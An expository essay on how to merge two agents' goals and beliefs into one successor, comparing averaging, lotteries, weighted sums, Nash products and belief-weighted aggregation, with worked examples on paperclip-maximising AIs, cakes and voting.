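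Averaging goals also requires a measure of the distance between them, and different measures can give different averages. Red light has a wavelength of about 700 nanometres and blue light about 450, so the average wavelength is 575, which is yellow. Averaging the frequencies instead gives a wavelength of about 548, which is green. Mixing red and blue paint gives purple. Red and Blue have no reason to care which of these is the true midpoint. Utilities don't have this problem, because each agent's preferences over gambles determine its utility function, except for the choice of zero and unit. The parties can compare any specific middle option with a coin flip without measuring distances.

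A fair compromise need not be the midpoint between two parties' favourite policies, even when all policies lie on a line. *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) defines a compromise using each party's ranking of the policies. A policy's score for a party is the fraction of all possible policies that the party likes no better than that one, and the compromise is the policy that maximizes the lower of the two scores. In one example, the parties' favourite policies are at 0.1 and 0.5 on a line from 0 to 1, and the second party dislikes moves to the left of its favourite twice as much as moves to the right. The compromise is at 0.375, where both parties' scores are 0.625, rather than at the midpoint of 0.3.

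The result still depends on how one counts policies. Echenique and Núñez prove that weighting some policies more than others can make any Pareto optimal policy the compromise, provided it isn't either party's favourite. Their scores also use only each party's ranking of the policies. Suppose the targets are at 0 and 1, and each party's utility is (1 − distance from its target)⁴. The rule picks the midpoint, which gives each party a utility of 0.0625, whereas a fair coin toss between the targets gives each an expected utility of 0.5. If lotteries counted as policies, the midpoint would no longer be Pareto optimal.

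### When a mixture is worse than its ingredients

Each astronomer wants only one of the two stars, but a mixture can also be bad for someone who likes both ingredients equally. A household with a petrol car and a diesel car might value 40 litres of either fuel equally, but it couldn't use a mixture of 20 litres of each in either car.

Economists say that preferences are *convex* if a mixture of two things is never worse than both of them. The household's preferences are *nonconvex*, because the mixture of fuels is worse than either fuel. A simple example from Echenique and Núñez is an agent whose utility on a line from 0 to 1 is |2*x* − 1|. This agent gets 1 at either end and 0 in the middle. An agent like this prefers a coin toss between the ends to the middle, since both results of the toss are better.

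The term "convex" is confusing because the voting literature uses it differently. There, a voter with a *convex utility function* has a curve that sags below the straight line between its ends, so the voter likes gambles and dislikes the middle. Convex *preferences*, by contrast, favour mixtures. The astronomers have convex preferences, because pointing the telescope closer to an astronomer's own star never makes the result worse for that astronomer, yet the midpoint is still worthless to both. So a mixture can do worse than a coin flip even when preferences are convex, though nonconvex preferences guarantee that some mixture will.

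Thresholds can make preferences nonconvex. Suppose a donor would be equally glad to pay for a well in either of two villages but has only enough money for one. If the donor gave each village half the money, neither would get a working well. Dai's AIs, which each need 60% of the universe, have thresholds too. Indivisible goods can have the same effect. A farmer who would be equally happy with a horse or an ox has no use for half of each.

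Petrol and diesel can be divided, and become useless only when someone mixes them. The household can solve its problem by keeping the fuels in separate cans. Red and Blue can similarly make 50 crates of red paperclips and 50 of blue. Separate halves don't help the donor or the farmer, who have to choose one option or draw lots. A bigger budget would shrink the donor's problem, though, because ten wells would allow five in each village.

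### Football, ballet and a musical

Economists and political scientists compared lotteries with middle positions long before anyone proposed merging AIs. In Zeckhauser's main example, the 101 Club has to choose one form of entertainment for all its members. Fifty members love football, fifty love ballet and one loves musicals. The football fans and the ballet fans each think a musical is only slightly better than the other group's favorite.

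If the members vote on two options at a time, the musical wins. It beats football by 51 votes to 50, because the ballet fans prefer it to football, and it beats ballet by the same margin. So the club chooses something that 100 of its 101 members hardly like. If a fair coin between football and ballet were also on the ballot, it would beat the musical by 100 votes to 1. Zeckhauser suggested that the centre could similarly dominate a political system without lotteries, such as that of the United States, even when the left and right would both rather gamble.

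The musical would be a good compromise if the football fans found ballet horrible, the ballet fans found football horrible, and both groups found the musical merely unexciting. No lottery would then appeal to both groups.

Voting on lotteries can also produce a cycle. Suppose the musical fan's second choice is football. Football then beats the coin by 51 votes to 50, because the musical fan joins the football fans. But the musical beats football, and the coin beats the musical, so every option loses to another. Zeckhauser proved that any lottery that beats the middle option in this way also loses to something else.

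This is a serious objection to letting a majority vote on lotteries, but it doesn't apply to a merger that needs both parties' consent. If both prefer the coin to purple paperclips, and both prefer some third plan to the coin, then both prefer the third plan to purple paperclips, so unanimous preferences can't form a cycle. Also, neither Red nor Blue is like the musical fan, who really wants the middle option.

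Shepsle (1972), in *The Strategy of Ambiguity*, applied the same idea to election campaigns by treating a vague candidate as a lottery over policies. He compared, for example, an even gamble on two positions with the position halfway between them. He criticised an earlier theory of elections by Anthony Downs for using only voters' favourite positions and ignoring the shape of their utility functions. Someone who merges two goals by averaging them makes the same mistake. According to Asako, Shepsle showed that if voters have convex utility functions, no policy or lottery can beat or tie with every other option in a majority vote.

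Political scientists have disagreed about how much this explains. Benjamin Page objected in *The Theory of Political Ambiguity* (1976) that the lottery theory makes weak predictions and explains only some kinds of vagueness. Callander and Wilson (2008), in *Context Dependent Voting*, cite studies finding that voters are somewhat risk-averse on average, whereas Shepsle's explanation needs voters who like risk. Asako replies that nobody has shown voters to be risk-averse on every issue. He quotes Kamada and Kojima's suggestion that voters may be risk-averse about economic policy but have convex utility functions on moral or religious questions.

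Asako's own model shows how much depends on the number of people in the middle. It has two equally large groups of voters at the extremes and a third group in the centre, which can be any size below half of the electorate. Voters at the extremes value the middle policy at *v*, and voters in the centre value either extreme at *v*. The candidates are unsure how people will vote. If *v* is below ½ and both candidates make the same promise, they leave out the middle policy when the central group's share of the voters is at most

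(1 − 2*v*) / (3 − 4*v*).

If *v* is 0.25, for example, the central group can be up to a quarter of the electorate. At exactly a quarter, the middle policy and a fair coin toss between the extremes give the same total utility across all voters. With no central group, as in a merger between two parties, the condition is just that *v* is below ½, which is the midpoint test again.

Evidence about voters may not apply well to AIs, because a designer can give a machine a utility function of any shape, including one that counts only exact matches. If a machine counts red paperclips, a nearly red one may be worth no more to it than unused metal.

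### What a competent weighted-sum maximiser would do

An obvious reply to the purple paperclip example is that a competent successor maximising a weighted sum of Red's and Blue's utilities would never make purple paperclips, because a purple crate scores zero and a red or blue crate scores more. In the telescope example, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, pointing at the first star scores 0.6, at the second 0.4, and halfway between them 0, so the successor will photograph the first star. The second astronomer may find this unacceptable, but it isn't worse for both astronomers than a coin toss.

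The reply is correct, but it only helps if someone has given the successor the right function to maximise. Suppose two programs each store a target as a number, and an engineer merges them by averaging the numbers. This works well for two thermostats with squared losses. With two telescopes, the successor would point at the empty space between their targets, and a more competent successor would only point there more accurately. If Red and Blue understood the purple deal, both would refuse it, since each could expect 40 crates from a war. The mistake is more likely when someone negotiates for them and knows their targets but not how they value the outcomes in between.

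A weighted-sum maximiser can also choose the middle option. Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, consider a couple choosing a restaurant. One prefers Italian to English and English to Chinese, and the other has the opposite ranking. Each person's favourite is worth 1 and their least favourite 0. With equal weights, the English restaurant has the highest total utility if their utilities for it add up to more than 1. This is Zeckhauser's condition on a different scale. So a successor with equal weights would choose the English restaurant unless some lottery is better for both.

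With unequal weights, the successor may reject a good compromise. Suppose the English restaurant is worth 0.6 to the first person and 0.5 to the second. These add up to 1.1, so no lottery between the Italian and Chinese restaurants is better for both. But with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the English restaurant scores 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.56 and the Italian restaurant scores 0.6, so the successor chooses Italian. The first person gets their favourite at the second's expense. Unequal weights never lead the successor to choose an English restaurant that both people would give up for a lottery.

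All of this assumes that the successor knows the true utilities, and the parties may have reasons to lie about them. Suppose the couple go to the English restaurant if their stated utilities for it add up to more than 1, and otherwise toss a fair coin between the other two. The first person's true utility for the English restaurant is 0.45 and the second's is 0.7. If both are honest, they go there, and the first person gets 0.45. The first person can force a coin toss, which is worth 0.5, by claiming that the English restaurant is worth only 0.2. Someone who values the English restaurant at more than 0.5 has an incentive to exaggerate how much they like it.

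Börgers and Postl prove that if each person's utility for the compromise is private and could be anything between 0 and 1, no rule can both make honesty each person's best strategy and always choose the option with the highest weighted sum. Their proof assumes that the couple can't pay each other. They also calculate how far the best rules that encourage honesty fall short, and find the loss surprisingly small.

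## Blended functions that reward balance

As the cake example showed, a weighted sum does not depend on how evenly the total is spread. A designer who dislikes one-sided results might replace it with a *concave blend*, in which each extra unit of utility counts for less the more a party already has. One example is the sum of the square roots of the utilities. Dividing Clip and Tack's 100 tonnes of metal evenly then scores √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1, while giving everything to Clip scores √100 = 10.

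The *Nash product*, the quantity that Nash bargaining maximises, also favours balance, and the designer can weight it with exponents. If neither machine would get anything without a deal, a successor that maximises (Clip's crates)^0.6 × (Tack's crates)^0.4 makes 60 crates of paperclips and 40 of thumbtacks. The 60-40 weights therefore produce a 60-40 split, which no weighted sum could guarantee.

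Ann and Bob's square roots were part of their own preferences. Here the machines' utilities are linear, and the designer applies a concave function to them afterwards. This does no harm as long as the metal divides freely and nothing is uncertain, because every lottery over divisions then gives the machines the same expected crates as some guaranteed division. But both machines can end up worse off when dividing the metal reduces the number of crates and holding a lottery doesn't.

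### When both would rather toss a coin

Suppose Clip and Tack share a factory for one year. It can make a million crates of paperclips or a million crates of thumbtacks. If it alternates between them, it loses a fifth of the year to retooling and makes 0.4 million crates of each. In millions of crates, the three plans are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) to Clip and Tack, and without a deal neither machine gets anything.

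Under the plain sum, the two extreme plans score 1 each and alternating scores 0.8, so a successor that maximises this sum picks one of the extremes. Under the sum of square roots, the extremes still score 1 each but alternating scores 2 × √0.4 ≈ 1.26, so a successor that maximises this sum chooses to alternate.

Both machines would rather toss a fair coin between the two extremes than alternate, since the coin is worth 0.5 to each and alternating is worth 0.4. But either result of the toss scores 1, so the coin's average score is also 1, and the successor still alternates. Maximising this blend of two utility functions therefore leaves both machines worse off than an available lottery. This can't happen with a weighted sum, because a lottery's score then depends only on the two expected utilities. The square-root score depends instead on which final outcomes the lottery can produce, and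 both outcomes here score lower because they are one-sided.

The loss can be much larger than a fifth. If alternating makes *m* million crates of each product, both machines prefer the coin whenever *m* is below 0.5. But the successor alternates whenever 2√*m* is more than 1, so whenever *m* is above 0.25. Under the blend, each machine can therefore lose almost half of what it would expect from the coin.

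Stronger preferences for balance make this worse. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes a family of blends, from the economist Hervé Moulin, in which a number α measures aversion to inequality. The plain sum has α = 0, the Nash product has α = 1, and as α grows without limit the blend becomes the minimum, which counts only the worse-off party. For α between 0 and 1, the score with equal weights is *u*1^(1 − α) + *u*2^(1 − α), so the sum of square roots has α = 0.5. The table shows how low the output from alternating can fall before the successor gives it up.

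| Aversion to inequality (α) | The successor alternates if each machine gets more than |
|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 500,000 crates |
| 0.5 (square roots) | 250,000 crates |
| 0.75 | 62,500 crates |
| 0.9 | 977 crates |
| 1 or more (product, minimum) | 0 crates |

At α = 0.9, the successor would give each machine 1,000 crates for certain instead of an even chance of a million.

### Averaging first or last

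The designer can avoid this result and keep the concave blend by changing the order of the calculation. The successor could first work out each machine's expected utility from the coin, which is 0.5, and then apply the blend to the pair (0.5, 0.5). The coin then scores 2 × √0.5 = 1.41 and beats alternating.

| Blend | Paperclips only | Alternating | Coin, blending the expected utilities | Coin, blending each outcome and then averaging |
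|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of square roots | 1 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The plain sum gives the same result whether the successor blends utilities before or after taking expectations, but for the other three blends the order determines whether it tosses the coin or alternates. If the successor blends expected utilities, no available lottery can be better for both parties than its choice, because that lottery would have scored higher.

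An ordinary expected-utility maximiser scores each final outcome first and then averages the scores. So a designer who replaces the weighted sum in a standard successor with √*u*1 + √*u*2 gets a system that refuses the coin flip, perhaps without realising there was a choice. For the system to accept the coin flip, the designer has to make it calculate each party's expected utility from a whole policy and only then combine the two numbers.

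Maximising the Nash product and maximising the sum of the logarithms lead to the same choice among certain outcomes, as Moore and colleagues note, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. With gambles, they can lead to different choices. Suppose the factory can try a new process that will give both machines a million crates or leave both with nothing, at even odds, or it can use an old process that gives each 0.6 million for certain. Both machines prefer the old process. But the average product is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 for the new process and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the old one, so a successor that averages products takes a gamble that neither party wants. A successor that averages logarithms refuses any gamble with the slightest chance of leaving a party with nothing, however much both parties want to take it, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

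### Myerson's timing effect

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asked which rules for choosing among utility pairs give the same result whether people apply them before or after they learn the facts. He proved that any rule that is Pareto optimal and satisfies a linearity condition must be utilitarian, meaning here that it maximises a weighted sum of utilities.

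*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2023) explains a later version of the linearity condition. An arbitrator who doesn't yet know which options will be available makes a plan that names a choice for each possible menu. The plan's expected utilities must equal those the rule would pick from the "expected" menu, which contains every combination of expected utilities that some plan could give the parties. The parties then have the same expected utilities whether they apply the rule now or wait until they know the menu.

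The Nash product fails this test. Suppose there is an even chance that the factory's thumbtack machinery is broken, in which case it can make only paperclips. If Clip and Tack find out before applying the product, they flip a fair coin when the machinery works, worth (0.5, 0.5), and make paperclips when it doesn't, worth (1, 0). On average Clip gets 0.75 and Tack 0.25, for a product of 0.1875. If they apply the product before finding out, the best plan is to make thumbtacks whenever the machinery works, which gives each of them 0.5 on average, for a product of 0.25. So Clip wants to wait and Tack wants to settle now, even though they agree on the rule and the odds.

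In a second theorem, Myerson weakened linearity to a concavity condition, which roughly requires that nobody loses when the parties apply the rule early. He also required that the rule's choice stay the same when options it didn't choose are removed. Only utilitarian rules and egalitarian rules, which equalise the parties' gains, satisfy both conditions together with Pareto optimality. The Nash product violates concavity, since Clip loses by settling early under it.

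Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*, later showed how close Nash's product is to a sum. Nash derived his solution from four axioms. Baris replaced the axiom about removing options with a weak form of linearity and obtained a rule that maximises the sum of the parties' proportional gains.

A successor that blends expected utilities also has to remember what it has already done. Suppose it tosses the coin and Clip wins. If it then multiplies the expected utilities again, making paperclips scores 0 and another toss scores 0.25, so it keeps tossing and never starts the machines. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) lists Myerson among several writers who made this criticism. He also reports a reply by the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal that the decision-maker can calculate expected utilities once, at the relevant time, and then let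 its later decisions depend on the past. A successor built this way would accept the result of the first toss and make paperclips.

### The case for judging final outcomes

Both machines prefer the coin toss, but it leaves one with a million crates and the other with nothing. A designer might reasonably object to this even if the odds were fair.

Economists who study inequality have argued about similar cases since 1967, when Peter Diamond used the example of an indivisible prize to criticise Harsanyi's theorem. In Fleurbaey's version, Ann and Bob both want the prize, and it is worth 4 to whoever gets it. Diamond thought tossing a coin was better than giving the prize to Ann outright. *Ex ante* egalitarians, who want expected utilities to be equal, agree with him. *Ex post* egalitarians, who look at how people end up, see no difference, because in both cases one person gets 4 and the other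 gets 0. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, note that examples rather than theorems have revealed this conflict.

Fleurbaey argues against the ex ante side with an example about climate change. Suppose climate change will either help the high latitudes and hurt the low ones or do the reverse, and the distribution of well-being will be much worse either way. For illustration, say that two regions each have a well-being of 5 now and face even odds of ending up at (9, 1) or (1, 9). Each region's expected well-being is still 5, so an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless while knowing that the result will be terrible. The sum of the square roots of final well-being falls from about 4.5 to 4 in either case.

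He supports this with a thought experiment about an adviser who knows exactly what will happen and ranks final outcomes just as you do. If the adviser would recommend the same option whatever the facts were, you should choose that option, since you already know what the advice would be. In the factory, an adviser who ranked outcomes by the sum of square roots would recommend alternating however the coin was going to land, so a designer who ranks outcomes that way can't consistently choose the coin.

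This is a good argument for a government that cares about inequality for its own sake. It is weaker for a merger, because neither Clip nor Tack ranks outcomes by how balanced they are. An adviser who shared Clip's goal would recommend the coin if it was going to land on paperclips and alternating otherwise, and Tack's adviser would recommend the opposite. Only the designer would get the same advice in both cases, but the designer's job is to build a successor for the two machines.

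The machines' utilities also reflect how averse they are to ending up with nothing. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, a utility of 0.4 for alternating means a machine is indifferent between alternating and a 40% chance of getting the whole year's output. A machine more averse to ending up with nothing would assign alternating a higher utility, perhaps 0.7, and would prefer it to the coin flip. A designer who adds a concave blend on top of these utilities counts this aversion twice.

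Whether the loser has a complaint may depend on whether it chose the gamble. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished *option luck*, the result of a risk someone could have foreseen and declined, from *brute luck*, the result of risks nobody took deliberately. *Egalitarianism, option luck* discusses his example of smokers who become ill and may count as having lost a gamble. Dworkin accepted that the difference can be one of degree. If a machine signed an agreement to toss a coin, knowing the odds and free to refuse, its loss would be about as clear a case of option luck as one could find.

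Peitler doubts that a coin toss is attractive in itself. He suggests that people like it partly because they enjoy being treated equally in public, partly because it is the obvious way to break a tie, and partly because it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. He asks readers to imagine the arbitrator tossing the coin in secret, which removes the first attraction. He also points out that the American Arbitration Association reports deciding clearly for one party in over 94.5% of its cases.

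But Peitler is comparing the coin toss with giving the item to one of the parties. His own rule measures each party's gain as a fraction of the most that party could get, then adds the fractions. In the factory, the coin toss, making only paperclips and making only thumbtacks each score 1, while alternating, which gives (0.4, 0.4), scores 0.8. So even an arbitrator who sees nothing special in a coin toss would have no reason to choose alternating.

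### Fleurbaey's compromise

Fleurbaey also objects to the averaged sum of square roots, because it can go against what everyone prefers even when no inequality can arise. Suppose the factory can alternate, for (0.4, 0.4), or try a new process with even odds of (1, 1) and (0, 0). Clip and Tack will end up equal either way, and both prefer the new process, which is worth 0.5 to each. But the successor alternates, because alternating scores 2 × √0.4 ≈ 1.26, while the new process has an average score of ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. A dislike of inequality can't justify this choice, which comes from the square roots making the successor more cautious than either machine.

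He proposes instead to find the *equally distributed equivalent* of each final outcome, which is the level of utility that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it, and then to average these levels. If we score outcomes by adding the square roots of people's utilities, (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) both score 1, so the equivalent of (1, 0) is 0.25.

| Plan | Equivalents of its possible outcomes | Average |
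|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shared gamble on the new process | 1 or 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin between paperclips and thumbtacks | 0.25 either way | 0.25 |

The successor now accepts the shared gamble but still refuses the coin, so Fleurbaey's method removes the needless caution but not the loss to both machines. He accepts that kind of loss on purpose. He proves that an evaluator must rank prospects by the average of their equivalents if it follows the all-knowing adviser, respects unanimous preferences when there is no risk, and respects them when everyone is sure to end up equal. None of these three conditions requires it to respect a unanimous preference for a gamble that will make people unequal.

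Fleurbaey admits that his method makes it hard to judge one group's situation separately from everyone else's. Suppose a third machine has a utility of 1 whatever the factory does. Alternating then has an equivalent of 0.57, and the shared gamble has an average of 0.56, so the successor goes back to alternating, even though Clip and Tack both want the gamble and the third machine is unaffected by it.

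According to Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014), anyone who wants more equality than Harsanyi's theorem allows has to choose "between irrationality and paternalism". In the factory, a successor that tosses the coin is irrational because it considers either result worse than alternating, while one that alternates is paternalistic because both machines have asked for the coin. For two parties merging by consent, paternalism seems harder to defend, since both could gain by agreeing to replace the successor's function.

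### What people choose

Moore and colleagues tested whether people's idea of a good compromise is closer to the sum or to the Nash product. They asked US adults to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups, and to choose the "best compromise". Depending on the version, the proposals reduced waiting times, travel times or the cost of a medical visit, or lengthened people's lives.

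In one scenario, a proposal saves one group $1 per visit and the other two $101 each, while another proposal saves each of the three groups $51. The unequal proposal has the higher sum of savings, 203 to 153, but the equal one has the higher product, 132,651 to 10,201.

The two rules usually agree. When every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, they disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios, or 0.8%. When the benefits could be anything from 1 to 101, they disagreed in about 17%. Moore and colleagues also applied both rules to existing datasets of moral judgments, and found disagreements in 89 of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine experiment and in 1,521 of 98,694 from the Value Kaleidoscope project. They describe these figures as rough, because the rate depends heavily on how one turns the judgments into numbers.

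Some participants saw only the numbers, and others also saw charts. In the area chart, the proposal with the highest sum covered the largest area, and in the volume chart, the one with the highest product filled the largest box. The table shows what participants chose when the rules gave different answers, with 216 responses in each row.

| Charts shown | Nash product's choice | Sum's choice | Remaining proposal |
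|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% |

Participants preferred the product's choice to the sum's in every row, and by the widest margin with the area chart, even though that chart should have helped the sum. Without charts, many participants may have been partly guessing. When the two rules agreed, only 42% of responses without charts matched the shared answer, compared with 64% to 76% in the other conditions. Participants also preferred the product to the minimum and to a version of the sum with a penalty for inequality.

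Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models, with written descriptions of the calculations instead of charts. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But on the scenarios with benefits of 1, 51 or 101, it needed a description of the product in the prompt to do better than chance at finding the answer that both rules agreed on. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller models were closer to guessing. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

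The human results support the designer's feeling that a good compromise shouldn't leave anyone with almost nothing. They don't settle the order of the calculation, because every proposal had a guaranteed outcome and nobody could choose a lottery. Suppose the health department drew lots to decide which group saves only $1. Each group would then expect to save about $68 per visit, more than the $51 it gets from the equal proposal. Participants who preferred $51 for everyone to a fixed $1, $101 and $101 might have welcomed the draw, or they might have objected that one group would still save only $1.

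## Merging agents that hold different beliefs

Clip and Tack want different things, but they agree about how likely each plan is to work. Parties that also disagree about the facts must decide what their successor will believe when they merge. Dai's message about paperclips and staples also includes an example in which two AIs would refuse to merge by the obvious method of averaging their beliefs along with their utilities.

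The AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. They can try combinations the next day for $1 each. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and the best other use of $1 at 2 units. Each is 90% sure it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because they have different *priors*, the probabilities an agent starts with before it sees any evidence.

If the AIs stay apart, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, or 0.7 after the fee. Suppose instead that they merge into a successor that averages their beliefs. If neither AI gave the other's guess any chance, the successor gives each guess a 45% chance. A try is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than the fee of 2, so the successor leaves the safe shut. The AIs can foresee this, so they don't merge. If each had put its remaining 10% on the other's guess, the successor would value a try at 0.5 × 3 =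 1.5, which is still less than the fee.

The result depends on who enjoys the contents, which Dai doesn't say. The table shows the result after fees in three possible cases, for a successor that weights both AIs equally.

| Who gains and who pays | Each AI expects, apart | What the successor does | Each AI expects, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever opens the safe keeps the contents, and each AI pays its own fee | 0.7 | Nothing | 0 |
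| Both enjoy the contents in full, and each AI pays for its own guess | 0.7 | Tries both guesses | 0.7 |
| Both have the same goal, so each fee costs both of them 2 | −1.3 | Nothing | 0 |

In the middle row, opening the safe is worth 3 to each AI and therefore 6 to the successor. A 45% chance of 6 is worth 2.7, so the successor pays the fee. In the bottom row, each AI thinks its own try is worthwhile and the other's is a waste of money. Both try, and each expects 2.7 − 4 = −1.3, so both would rather merge into a successor that does nothing.

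Dai's conclusion therefore holds only if the AIs are competing for the contents. He presented the example as a problem with different priors rather than different utility functions, but the example depends on both differences.

### A cake and a sensor reading

Critch gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake, 30 from the whole cake and 0 from none, so the second half is worth less than the first. The robot's sensor will show the cake with either a red or a green tint. Alice is 90% sure the tint will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The tint has no effect on the cake, and each knows what the other believes.

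Suppose the robot maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights of *r* on Alice's and 1 − *r* on Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and halving it scores 20 whatever *r* is. The robot therefore halves the cake if *r* is between one third and two thirds.

They could also toss a coin for the cake, or bet on the sensor, with Alice getting the whole cake if the tint is red and Bob getting it if the tint is green.

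| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Toss a fair coin for the whole cake | 15 | 15 |
| Bet the whole cake on the sensor reading | 27 | 27 |

Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet. So by their own beliefs, both do worse with the weighted sum than with another plan available to the robot. The robot has the right utilities, positive weights and a full set of options, and it makes no mistakes, so only the difference in beliefs can explain the loss.

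By Critch's Proposition 10, no fixed weight makes the robot carry out the bet, and every fixed weight leaves at least one of Alice and Bob expecting less than 27. If *r* is below one third, Bob always gets the whole cake. If *r* is exactly one third, halving the cake ties with giving it all to Bob. The robot could let the tint break the tie, but Alice still can't expect more than 20. Above one half, the same cases apply with Alice and Bob swapped.

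Both of them are worse off than with the bet only when the robot halves the cake. If the weight is very lopsided, one of them is certain to get the whole cake, which is worth 30, more than the bet.

This time the problem comes from giving Alice the same weight whether the tint is red or green. Averaging beliefs isn't the cause, because the robot has already seen the tint when it cuts the cake, and nobody is unsure about anything that affects the utilities.

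### Weights that follow the evidence

By Critch's Lemma 3, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the players' expected utilities. This is still true when the players disagree, provided that each expected utility comes from that player's own beliefs. His Theorem 8 turns this fact about whole policies into a rule for single decisions. At each step, the machine should choose the action that maximises

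*w*1 × *P*1 × *E*1 + *w*2 × *P*2 × *E*2.

Here *w*1 is player 1's starting weight, and *E*1 is the utility player 1 would expect from the action, given what the machine has seen. *P*1 is the probability player 1's beliefs gave to the machine's observations so far, given the actions it took. The other three terms are the corresponding values for player 2.

The machine uses Alice's beliefs to judge what is good for Alice and Bob's to judge what is good for Bob, without ever blending the two. It shifts weight towards the player whose beliefs better predicted its observations.

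Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the tint is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27 and halving it scores 20, so Alice gets all of it. If the tint is green, Bob gets all of it. The outcomes are the same for any starting weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 (about 0.18 and 0.82).

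With equal starting weights, the machine chooses a bet only when Alice and Bob are each more than two-thirds sure of their colour, because the second half of the cake is worth less to them than the first. If each were only 60% sure, each would expect 18 from the bet, less than they would get from half the cake, so the machine would split it evenly.

Under this rule, the successor tries both guesses on the safe. It judges each guess by the beliefs of the AI that made it, and the first AI expects a gain of 0.7 from its guess.

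Critch proves the theorem with an imaginary coin that lands before the machine starts, with odds of *w*1 to *w*2. If it lands on side 1, the world works as player 1 believes and the machine should maximise player 1's utility. If it lands on side 2, the same is true of player 2. The machine doesn't observe the result. The best policies for this imaginary problem are exactly the Pareto-optimal policies for the real players. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would treat each observation as evidence about the result, and would gradually give more weight to the player with the better predictions.

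If the players share the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights never change and the machine maximises Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum. But even a small disagreement can eventually give one player almost complete control. Suppose the players start with equal weights, the first gives each of a thousand independent events a 60% chance, and the second gives each a 50% chance. If 600 of the events happen, the first player's weight ends up more than 500 million times the second's.

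*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* reports a small simulation of this rule. An agent crosses a frozen lake on a grid for two principals. Principal 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move goes as planned. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that one move in five goes astray. On a lake where every move worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Under Principal 2's beliefs, the chance of eight successes in a row was only 0.8⁸, or about 17%. On a slippery lake, the agent's first move went astray. Principal 1 had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero, and no later observation could restore it.

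The experimenters also estimated how much reward Principal 2, the losing principal, would still expect at each step. This estimate stayed high until the agent turned away, then fell sharply. They note that a principal in this position might be tempted to end the cooperation.

Players may also gain by misstating their beliefs, a problem that Critch leaves for later work. Suppose Alice falsely claims to think the two tints equally likely. If the tint is red, she still gets the whole cake. If it is green, her weight is now 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and Bob's is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and these are close enough that the robot halves the cake. Under her true beliefs, she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than the 20 he would get from a robot that always halves the cake.

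### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both want the bet only because they disagree about the sensor. If they both believed the tint would be red with probability *p*, the bet would be worth 30*p* to Alice and 30(1 − *p*) to Bob, a total of 30 whatever *p* is. Halving the cake gives them 40 in total. For both to prefer the bet, *p* would have to be above two thirds and also below one third. At least one of them must therefore be wrong about the sensor, and they agree on the bet only because of that error.

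In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls it *spurious unanimity* when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to have a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens want the old way of life to disappear, and expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and people to end it. The others love the old way of life, and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience and change nothing else. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation will pay for it. Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat this unanimity as a reason to build, because the citizens' reasons conflict.

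*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a starker example, a duel that either of two gentlemen can call off. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so he expects at least 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting and prefers to fight. But if they fight, their utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins.

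The safe example is similar when the AIs compete for the contents. Trying a combination is worth the fee only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. If only one combination opens the lock, two different guesses can't both be that likely. If both AIs try, they spend 4 units of utility in total to get contents worth 3, so the successor's decision to leave the safe shut seems less unreasonable.

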